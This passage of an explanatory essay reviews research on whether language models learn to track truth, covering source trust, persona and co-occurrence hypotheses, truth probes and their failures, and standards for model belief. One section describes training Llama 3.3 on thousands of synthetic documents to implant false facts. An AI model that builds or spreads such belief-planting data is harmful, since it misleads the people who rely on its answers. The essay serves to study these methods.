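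This may not be trust, because a source that is always wrong works somewhat like the words "is not", and the model might have learned what the two strings mean rather than which source to believe. The researchers find this interpretation interesting but don't think it would have let anyone predict the result. Awkwardly, they also found that on questions asking for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions from a completely new source than with those from the reliable one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that a model infers how reliable a source is from how well the source's claims explain the rest of the training data.

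A later experiment found little sign of this trust in a more realistic setting. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, by training it on 40,000 artificial documents per fact. The model accepted the false facts about equally whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered more.

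This is consistent with the experiment with aliases. Slocum and colleagues' documents about a given fact all contained the same false account, so the model never had to choose between two sources in the new material. A famous institution's name may also have little effect if the model has not learned that documents naming it are more accurate.

Developers can show a model where each page came from by placing its web address before its text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens did as well on benchmarks as one trained normally on 100 billion, but that adding page quality scores didn't help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests, as a preliminary hypothesis, that models given addresses may learn to favour useful sources.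 The addresses could also speed up learning by indicating each page's topic, and these results don't show which of two conflicting claims a model would adopt.

Models also respond to sources named in a question, without any change to their parameters. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models clearly prefer information from sources with a reputation for credibility. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how far models changed their answers barely correlated with a source's actual reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07), but correlated much more strongly with the models' own estimates of its reliability (0.46). The models apparently relied on these estimates, which were often wrong.

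### From mathematics to ordinary text

Krestnikov also tried his experiment on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one version he made the errors coherent by replacing names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Half of the training text was original and half was altered. Models of up to 86 million parameters preferred the original in 46–49% of new pairs, so they had no detectable preference for the truth. Each paragraph had only one false version, so the false text wasn't divided among competing versions. However, the false versions were longer on average, and he could not properly correct for that.

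When he replaced each name with a random one, pair accuracy rose to about 70%, but this result is almost uninformative. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, so the number of possible false versions was enormous, and a model that only matched frequencies would have given the true version a higher probability in nearly every pair. Even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible replacements. A model trained only on the original text gave the correct name just 5.6% of the total probability, so the correct share is useless as a measure.

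The result for coherent errors is more relevant to popular myths, because people who are wrong about knuckle cracking nearly all give the same wrong answer. If the result carries over, a model has no built-in tendency to favour the true claim, and its answer depends on how common each claim is and on cues such as style, source or the sort of person who seems to be writing.

However, a myth usually conflicts with other claims in the corpus, such as what doctors know about joints. When Krestnikov added checks that connected his false rules to other calculations, the pair accuracy of the 86-million-parameter model rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. This suggests that conflict with other facts can help a model favour the truth, but he didn't measure the correct share for this experiment, and pair accuracy had misled him before.

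On ordinary text, comparing one true sentence with one false sentence can understate or exaggerate a model's preference for the truth, because a claim can be worded in many ways. Someone can say that knuckle cracking is harmless by mentioning gas bubbles, Donald Unger's hand or the lack of evidence, while most people who believe the myth just say that cracking causes arthritis. Each true sentence may then get less probability than the false one, even if the model gives the true claim more probability overall.

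## How can a model form a signal for truth without being told what is true?

Pretraining supplies no labels for truth, and Krestnikov's models usually didn't prefer correct solutions to coherent errors. But researchers have often found truth directions in trained language models, which are directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe earlier findings that a single direction can work across subjects, separating "2 + 2 = 4" from "The capital city of France is Rome". A model would presumably form such a signal only if distinguishing true statements from false ones helped it predict text.

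### Guessing who is writing

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model learns about truth by learning about authors. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the conspiracy site InfoWars both publish claims about COVID vaccines, and a model has to predict both. No author is right about everything, but authors who are mostly right may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The researchers call a cluster of such authors a truthful persona. A model that can identify the kind of author will predict the rest of the page better, just as distinguishing medical pages from family advice lowered the loss in the knuckle example.

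The persona hypothesis is that models infer the persona behind the text so far, represent it in their activations and continue in the same manner. Under this hypothesis, they can do so only if truthful authors share recognisable features.

They first tested this on Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions. They gave it the questions in TruthfulQA and recorded its activations before it began to answer. A probe trained on half of the questions then predicted whether Alpaca's answers to the other half would be true. It was right up to about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for always predicting a false answer, since Alpaca answered most questions falsely. On F1, a measure that also takes account of how well the probe picks out the rarer true answers, it scored about 65%, clearly above chance. There was no answer yet for the probe to check, and Joshi and colleagues think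 it detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

They then trained Alpaca further on 80% of the questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the remaining 164. They also tried 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark. The percentages of true answers were:

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
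|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary search questions (MS MARCO) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The training questions taught Alpaca little about the test questions. Knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality, for instance, doesn't help with a question about climate. Joshi and colleagues therefore think the training switched Alpaca to a persona it had already learned. Training on a fifth of the data worked as well as training on four fifths, which also suggests that Alpaca learned little that was new.

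But outside TruthfulQA, training on false answers clearly made Alpaca less truthful about the other misconceptions, while training on true answers raised its score by only five points, with a margin of error of more than ten points on each score. Some of the large gain on TruthfulQA may come from habits that suit that test, such as answering "no", which the researchers acknowledge is often correct there. The experiment is better evidence that Alpaca had learned to sound like a misinformed person than that it had learned a general way of being right.

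### Arithmetic with invented authors

Researchers can't control who writes what on the web, so Joshi and colleagues made an artificial corpus of equations. Each equation began with a symbol for its author and used a made-up operator with two possible meanings. For example, an operator might mean addition or subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. The researchers picked one meaning of each operator at random and called it true. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful authors used it at most 20% of the time.

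In one corpus, two authors were truthful about every operator and two about none. In another, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. The researchers trained small models from scratch on each corpus, then trained probes to predict whether a model was about to give the true answer. They trained the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the rest. The probes did better when the corpus had a truthful group, and their results varied widely when it didn't.

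The group also affected how a model answered for a new author on an operator missing from that author's examples. When the corpus contained consistently truthful authors and consistently untruthful ones, the model gave true answers for a new truthful author and false answers for a new untruthful one. When the authors had scattered beliefs, it gave false answers even for the most truthful new author, apparently because the most similar author in the corpus was wrong about that operator.

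Further probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever author was writing. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one. If larger models do the same, that would help explain why a little further training changed Alpaca so much, since the training only had to change which answer was selected.

The random choice of which meaning to call true limits what this experiment can show about truth. With two authors on each side, the researchers could have swapped the names "truthful" and "untruthful" without materially changing the corpus. The model learned that certain authors agree with one another, but the probe needed labelled examples to identify which group was named "truthful". Dawid and Skene's method has the same problem when nothing rules out the solution with the labels swapped.

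### Truths and falsehoods that come together

Ravfogel and colleagues ask whether a model could form a signal for truth without cues to who wrote a text, such as the names of the invented authors or the recognisable style that real authors often have. They propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model might predict the rest of the page better by raising the probability that it will also call the earth flat.

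Their artificial corpus consists of sequences with four parts:

$$x,\;y,\;x',\;y'$$

Here *x* and *x′* are subjects, and *y* and *y′* are attributes. A true sequence might be "the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". A truth bit, which the model never sees, applies to the whole sequence. With probability *ρ* both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are drawn at random from all possible attributes.

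Suppose that *ρ* is 0.99 and there are 512 attributes. A model that ignores the truth bit has to make the same prediction about Churchill whatever the sequence claimed about France. It does best by giving "British" about 99% and each wrong attribute about 0.002%, which costs it 15.6 bits whenever a wrong attribute appears. A model that has noticed that the sequence is false can spread its probability evenly and lose only 9 bits. It can also be completely confident in true sequences, which saves a little more. With many attributes, the average saving approaches the binary entropy of *ρ*:

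$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The saving is greatest at *ρ* = 0.5, at 1 bit. At *ρ* = 0.99 it is about 0.08 bits, because so few sequences are false. A model can work out the truth bit from the sequence's claim about France, provided it already knows that the capital is Paris. A randomly chosen attribute would be right only once in 512 times.

### How the model checks a claim

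Ravfogel and colleagues studied this in a very small transformer, a cut-down version of the usual design for language models. When it reaches Churchill, it averages information from the earlier tokens, and what it adds for the claim about France is proportional to:

$$\zeta(x,y)=\beta_1 u_{g(x)}-\beta_2 u_{y}+\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\alpha_1 e_{x}$$

The vectors *e* represent subjects and the vectors *u* represent attributes. The attribute that the model has stored for *x* is *g*(*x*), while *g*<sup>−1</sup>(*y*) is the subject that *y* belongs to, and the α's and β's are positive numbers that the model learns. Reading "France" adds Paris and subtracts France, and reading "Paris" does the reverse. If all four numbers equal 1, these terms cancel completely. If the sequence contains "Rome" instead of "Paris", the result is Paris − Rome + Italy − France, a vector of length 2. The vector is therefore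 smaller when the stated attribute matches the stored one.

The model then normalises the whole vector by dividing it by its length. Suppose, using invented sizes, that the vector also contains one unit for "British", which the model has recalled for Churchill, and one unit for the position in the sequence. After "Paris", the length is √2, so the "British" part becomes 0.71. After "Rome", the leftovers increase the length to √6, so the "British" part becomes only 0.41. The model turns such scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so this difference has a large effect. If it first multiplies the scores by ten and chooses among 200 attributes, "British" gets about 86% after "Paris" but only 19% after "Rome". "Paris" also gets 19%, because it is one of the leftovers. The actual toy model produced the same kind of tie between the two stored attributes.

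Normalisation also makes a truth direction possible here. Measuring a vector along one direction gives a score, and without normalisation a claim's score is the sum of a contribution from the subject and one from the attribute. The scores for France–Paris and Italy–Rome then add up to the same total as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so no threshold can put both true claims above both false ones. After normalisation, the unit that marks the position has shrunk to 0.71 in true sequences and 0.41 in false ones, so a threshold between these values separates the true sequences from the false ones.

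### Memorising first

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, with *ρ* at 0.99 and 512 subjects. The model memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches and predicted them confidently in both true and false sequences. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, a probe suddenly became able to separate true from false. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute less probability in false sequences, which lowered its loss.

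This order makes sense, since a model can't compare a claim with an attribute it hasn't stored. The truth signal also brought a much smaller reward than memorising the facts. It took longer to appear as false sequences became rarer, but it still appeared when they made up one in a thousand. When there were no false sequences, the model learned to ignore the earlier claim and never formed the signal.

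The researchers found the same two phases in small transformers trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs simple facts with false alternatives. They arranged the corpus so that every true sentence came with another true one and every false sentence with another false one. The result shows that this clustering is enough to produce a truth signal, at least for one type of fact at a time, but not that it produces the signals in models trained on ordinary text.

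The dependence on stored facts suggests that any such signal should be weaker on obscure subjects, which models recall less reliably.

### Do pretrained models work this way?

Ravfogel and colleagues gave the pretrained model Llama-3-8B sentences about which languages people speak. The model gave the correct language about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. The researchers also took the difference between the model's average activations for true and for false sentences and added a multiple of it to the activations in one layer. This tended to make the correct language more probable, even after false sentences.

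Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows how the model acquired the behaviour. Language models are good at continuing many kinds of patterns in a prompt, and two people paired with the wrong languages form a pattern, so Llama could have picked it up even if false statements never clustered in its corpus.

Another test followed Pythia-6.9B, whose developers saved copies of it throughout pretraining. At each stage, the researchers measured how often it completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the surrounding statements were true. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing. Some of the results were:

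| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases here, because false contexts continued to make the model less certain after its recall of facts had levelled off. But recall and the probe's score mostly rose together, without the long delay seen in the toy model. The researchers suggest that new facts kept appearing throughout Pythia's training, which would blur the phases. They also found no evidence that normalisation created the separation in Pythia, which built up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one way a truth signal could form, and the signal in Pythia seems to have formed differently.

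### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

The hypothesis also implies that false assertions in ordinary writing tend to cluster in the same article. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with a dataset of events mentioned in documents. Of the 71,274 mentions whose labels were certain, 2.09% were labelled "certain-false". If these labels were scattered at random, both members of a pair of mentions from the same document would be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high, and the researchers conclude that false assertions do tend to cluster.

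However, the labels do not record false assertions. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who made the *MAVEN-FACT* dataset, told annotators to judge each event from the text alone and to label it certain-false if the text indicates that it did not happen. In one of their examples, a driver brakes and reverses the engine but is unable to stop in time. "Stop" is certain-false because the driver did not stop, though the sentence reporting this may be true. The documents come from an earlier dataset, *MAVEN*, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe them as Wikipedia documents, not news articles as Ravfogel and colleagues call them.

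Mentions of events that didn't happen therefore cluster in these documents. This is unsurprising, since an article about a failed rescue will probably mention several. One annotation rule may add to the clustering. When annotators labeled an event as not having happened, they were to give the same label to any event marked as its precondition, so one label could produce others in the same document. The figures are not evidence for or against false claims clustering together.

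The clustering would be weak even if the labels had meant what Ravfogel and colleagues took them to mean. The chance that an event is certain-false rises from about 2.1% to 4.3% when another event in the same document is known to be certain-false. On average, knowing one label provides roughly 0.0003 bits of information about the other. It would provide about 0.15 bits if all the labels in a document matched, as they do in the toy corpus because of the truth bit. A model can combine evidence from many earlier statements, so the total benefit could be larger, but the signal is far more useful in the toy corpus than it would be in these documents.

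The hypothesis is still plausible. Someone who thinks the moon landing was a hoax is probably more likely than most people to hold other false beliefs, and may write about several of them on one page. But a page that debunks myths puts false claims next to true ones. A proper test would need fact-checkers to judge the claims in a large sample of ordinary pages against outside evidence.

### When the common answer is wrong

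In Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. They acknowledge this and similarly describe the truth that earlier researchers found in pretrained models as consistency with the majority of training examples. Because errors in the corpus are random, no single false claim becomes common, and the correct attribute remains the most common one even when most sequences are false. With *ρ* at 0.1 and 512 attributes, the correct attribute appears about 10% of the time, while each wrong attribute appears about 0.2% of the time.

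They did not test a case where the frequent attribute was wrong, but the result for this corpus is easy to work out. Suppose the attribute most often paired with knuckle cracking is "arthritis". The model would store "arthritis" whether or not cracking causes it. A page repeating the myth would match what the model had stored, so the model would become more confident in its prediction of the page's next claim, such as that Paris is the capital of France. If the page correctly said "harmless" instead, the mismatch would make the model less confident in that prediction.

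The persona hypothesis allows for a better outcome, because a writer who disagrees with the majority about knuckles can still agree with it about nearly everything else. In the earlier example, 24 of the 30 pages that called knuckle cracking harmless were medical pages, compared with 16 of the 70 that blamed it for arthritis. Suppose, again using invented percentages, that 99% of the other claims on medical pages agree with the most common view on their subjects, compared with 80% on the advice pages. The other claims on a page that says "harmless" will then agree with the common view about 95% of the time, compared with 84% on a page that says "arthritis". To predict those claims well, a model should be more confident that they match the common view after reading "harmless" than after reading "arthritis", even though "arthritis" is the more common answer.

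Ravfogel and colleagues' small model uses the same stored association to predict an answer and to check it, so the common answer is also the one that passes the check. A larger model might predict and check separately, still predicting "arthritis" in an ordinary conversation while grouping "harmless" with the claims of careful writers. Li, Cao and colleagues trained models on contradictory biographies, and these models learned something similar when they came to favour newspapers whose claims usually agreed with the rest of the text.

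That still makes agreement the standard, but across many subjects instead of one. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field accept, but a model has no list of experts. If the people who are wrong about knuckles also agree with one another about diet, vaccines and the moon landing, and write most of the pages on all these subjects, their pages will look like the reliable ones.

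## Does that signal follow truth or what sounds true?

A signal that helps a model predict text might follow truth or something that usually accompanies truth, such as what most people say. Researchers look for such signals with probes, but a probe that sorts true statements from false ones may be detecting some other difference between them.

### How a probe can learn the wrong thing

The simplest truth probe needs only two averages. A researcher takes the activations at one layer, often at the full stop, where the model has read the whole sentence. She averages them for the statements labelled true and for those labelled false, then subtracts:

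$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

This difference is the truth direction, *θ*. To classify a new statement, she measures how far its activations lie along *θ* and checks whether they fall on the true or false side.

Any difference between the true and false statements can affect *θ*. If most of the true statements are about cities and most of the false ones are about medicine, *θ* will partly point from medicine towards cities, and the probe may classify false statements about cities as true. Researchers can prevent this by pairing each city with both its correct country and a wrong one. Other properties are harder to balance. True statements are often more probable as text, most people believe them, and a careful author would agree with them.

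Probes that work on simple statements can fail on negated ones. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained the word "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) added negated statements to a set of common facts in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the accuracy of such probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Perhaps the probes had learned that penguins and flying don't go together, in which case they would label both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as false.

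### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on labels can also learn the labellers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, it trains the probe to give the two versions probabilities *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> that make this loss small:

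$$L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. The total loss is 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5, and zero for probabilities of 1 and 0.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews that the models had to classify as positive or negative. One model had trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five models, their probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. The model's activations apparently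 still contained correct answers that it no longer gave. Most of the other models were not misled by these prompts.

Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't be used to tell which end of the direction means "true". Dawid and Skene's model has the same ambiguity. Burns and colleagues chose whichever option gave the higher accuracy, which required labels. They suggest that conjunctions could resolve the ambiguity instead. "A and B" can't be true more often than A alone, but it would seem to be if the labels were swapped. A learner would then have to know what "and" means, but not which claims are true.

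Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a probe that tracks that property and has zero loss. For example, a probe could accept "Yes" for every question that mentions an animal and "No" for every other question. Its answers would be confident and consistent but have nothing to do with truth. The theorem doesn't show that a simple probe could compute every such property, or that training would find such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments.

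In one experiment, the researchers added "Banana" to the end of half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The probes then did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. Many of those trained with contrast-consistent search had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, each prompt included the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The researchers admit that the probes might have learned something even simpler, such as whether the last word of the prompt matched the word Alice had used.

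In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it never stated her opinion of the text to be classified. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search matched her wrong answers, though they were mostly right about other subjects. Two other ways of finding a direction without labels stayed accurate, so the problem depends partly on the method.

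Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the properties that behave as consistently as truth are few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the right one. They argue that representing what different political groups, cultures and superstitious people believe would help a model predict internet text. Their argument seems sound, since an astrologer who thinks that Libras are friendly will also deny that they are unfriendly, so checking negations can't separate her opinions from the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" leaves the next most prominent difference, which need not be knowledge.

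### Truth and likely text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to labels but used much simpler statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy. It's hard to see how a probe could do that by recognising a topic.

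They also checked whether the probes were detecting probable text rather than truth. Among statements about Spanish words, truth was strongly correlated with the probability that the largest model gave the text (0.95). When they inserted "not", the correlation became −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in" a model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. They then trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of text that stated no facts. These probes did well on datasets where true statements were more probable than false ones, but worse than chance on some where they weren't. The truth probes were therefore using more than probability.

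To find out whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark gave them a Spanish word with a translation and asked whether the statement was true. They then shifted the activations along a probe's direction. In the table, 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. All the directions come from subtracting averages:

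| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction found from cities had a large effect on answers about Spanish, which is good evidence that the models use it. But the direction for likely text also had a surprisingly large effect, and in the 13-billion-parameter model it had a larger effect than the direction found from numbers. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because true statements about Spanish words are also likely text. They don't fully explain why a direction that classifies statements badly can change a model's answers so much.

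They also acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from common belief, since nearly everyone who has an opinion knows that Denver is not in Vietnam. Adding "not" doesn't separate them either, because people who believe that Paris is in France also reject "Paris is not in France", so a signal for common opinion would handle the negation correctly.

Later researchers disagree about how widely one truth direction applies. According to the review in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes have carried over well to simple logical variations of statements but less well to difficult question sets, and a sentence placed before a statement can change the probe's output. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the directions found on seven datasets were largely at right angles to one another, and that training on a mixture of tasks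 did not solve the problem. The review also cites a study where training on more than 40 datasets did help. Part of the disagreement may arise because some probes classify statements as true or false, while others predict whether a model's own answer is correct. A model could have one general truth signal for statements and many separate signals that a question is difficult for it.

### Statements that a model knows nothing about

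All these probes must classify a statement as true or false, even if its subject never appeared in the model's training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, attribute this to three mistaken assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction, that researchers' labels match what the model has learned, and that the signal is at the end of the sentence. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for instance, nothing is true or false before "Latvia", yet existing probes confidently classified words such as "the" and "of" as true or false.

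Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead define truth relative to the model. A statement is true for the model if what the model learned in training gives the statement enough support, false if it gives the negation enough support, and neither if it gives neither enough support. By this definition, "Knuckle cracking causes arthritis" could be true for a model trained on enough pages repeating it.

It is hard to check what a model has never learned, so the researchers invented entities for statements labelled "neither", such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their roughly 22,700 statements cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, with and without "not". Their probe, called sAwMIL, first learns which words in a sentence carry the signal, then uses three classifiers, one each to separate true, false and neither statements from the rest. They also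 used separate statements to calibrate the probe's output, so that it returns a set of labels containing the right one with a chosen probability, and a set with two labels indicates uncertainty.

The tests covered 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The older probes often confidently classified statements about invented cities as true or false. They also did worse on kinds of statement they had not been trained on, and in some settings they did worse than simply asking the model. The models' own answers tended to favour one option, such as "false". sAwMIL did better than both the older probes and the models' answers, and it generalised best to new subjects.

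When the researchers shifted activations along its direction for truth, the probability of the correct next word rose by 0.44 standard deviations more than that of a random word. The difference was 0.41 for a probe designed to allow for negation and only 0.16 for one based on subtracting averages. Subtracting averages had worked best in Marks and Tegmark's interventions, but they had asked the models to judge statements, not complete them, so a direction may matter for one task and hardly matter for the other.

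Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for truth and falsehood were far from opposite, and concluded that models don't represent the two symmetrically. However, the third category could produce this result by itself. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3). Subtracting the average of the other two groups gives (1.5, −1.5) for truth and (−1.5, −1.5) for falsehood. These directions are at right angles, even though the true and false statements lie at exactly opposite points. Their probe is more complicated, but the same effect may explain part of the result.

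Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method only partly avoids the assumption about labels. They still trained it to separate true from false using databases of cities and medicines, and it guarantees something about how well its results match those labels, not about what the model has learned. The invented statements may also be easy to recognise because they contain strange words. A model might process a statement about a real but obscure village quite differently, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that more natural examples of missing knowledge need testing.

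### Surprising truths during pretraining

A more direct way to separate truth from plausibility is to test models on true claims that sound false and false claims that sound true. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using prompts rather than probes. They tested copies of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo3 saved during pretraining. Each prompt began with correctly labelled claims that were plainly true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. The model then had to judge a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or a common misconception, such as that frogs are reptiles.

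The examples fit two rules equally well, "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true", but the rules give different answers on the test claims. Those claims were 287 surprising truths, each preceded by eight examples, and 277 misconceptions, each preceded by 100 examples.

The models' accuracy repeatedly rose and fell between saved copies instead of improving steadily. The same happened in Apertus, another family of open models. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. They plot the results for truth but don't state the size of the swings. The sharpest swing they describe comes from an arithmetic test in which the answers to the examples were 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model could continue the sequence instead of doing the arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

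Random noise probably doesn't explain the swings. Wen and colleagues averaged each result over four random selections of examples, and the same models' scores on ten ordinary datasets were stable. The swings also remained when they measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers instead of counting right answers. One further training step barely changed the models' behaviour, so the swings must build up over many steps. The researchers think that general and shallow ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the latest training text affects which one the model uses. This is plausible, but they have tested the effect of training text only in a small experiment with the arithmetic task.

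The swings in the truth test are less clearly about truth. The right answer is "True" for every surprising truth and "False" for every misconception. If a model became more likely to answer "True" for any reason, its score would rise on the surprising truths and fall on the misconceptions, even if it had learned nothing about either. A model can also answer wrongly because it doesn't know the relevant fact, such as how long a day on Mercury lasts.

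A prompted test measures what a model does with the examples it gets. A copy of OLMo3 that judges by plausibility might still have activations that separate surprising truths from misconceptions, just as UnifiedQA's activations still contained right answers after the answers it gave had got worse. A probe trained on the same copies could show whether the signal changes or only the model's use of it does, but Wen and colleagues did not train one.

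### When would such a signal count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some sceptics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. They reply that evolution selected people for having descendants, not for being right, yet people track the truth about many things because it is useful. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a model also tracks the truth. They propose four standards for calling a signal inside a model a belief, and a signal can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

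The *accuracy* standard requires the signal to be mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to be right. Researchers can apply it only to settled questions, so they can't use it to check whether a signal is right about free will or the value of multivitamins. They also can't use it to distinguish truth from being "believed by most Westerners", one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, when the two coincide on every test statement.

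*Coherence* requires the signal to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Herrmann and Levinstein think that many things besides belief would pass, including what most Westerners believe. They are nearly right about negations, but majority opinion can fail a test with "and". If 60% of people believe A, 60% believe B, and the two beliefs are independent, a majority believes each claim but only 36% believe both. Testing conjunctions of disputed claims might therefore expose a signal that follows the majority, but it would not expose one that follows a single consistent author or opinions nearly everybody shares.

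*Uniformity* requires the same signal to work across subjects, so that researchers can find it using statements about numbers and then read it in statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard mainly because it makes the signal useful. A model that tracked truth separately in every subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them where the answer was unknown. The directions at right angles on seven datasets are evidence against uniformity, at least for simple probes.

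Finally, *use* requires the signal to affect what the model does. Suppose somebody asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift the signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that signal as a belief. The interventions on Spanish words are a narrower test because they changed only whether the model called a statement true.

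By these standards, existing truth signals only partly resemble beliefs. They are accurate on simple facts and affect some answers, but their coherence and uniformity depend on the model, the probe and the kind of statement. Even a signal that met all four standards could follow what people say rather than what is true, since a person who learns everything from others can have real beliefs that are false.

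### Claims that most of the corpus gets wrong

The most informative test would use claims that most of a model's corpus gets wrong. Researchers could train a probe on settled facts, where labelling statements by truth or by common opinion gives the same result, and then apply it to these claims. For example, most writers in the corpus might blame knuckle cracking for arthritis. The probe would label that claim true if it had found a signal for common opinion, but might label it false if the signal reflected what careful authors write or whether a claim conflicts with other facts. Researchers would have to keep such myths out of the probe's training data, because otherwise the probe could learn to recognise myths.

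The developers of OLMo3 and Apertus have released all their training data, so someone could count how often documents assert or deny each claim. Those counts matter because a misconception common among people may be rare in text. Most pages that discuss whether frogs are reptiles probably say they are amphibians, so even a model that followed the majority of its corpus could get that question right.

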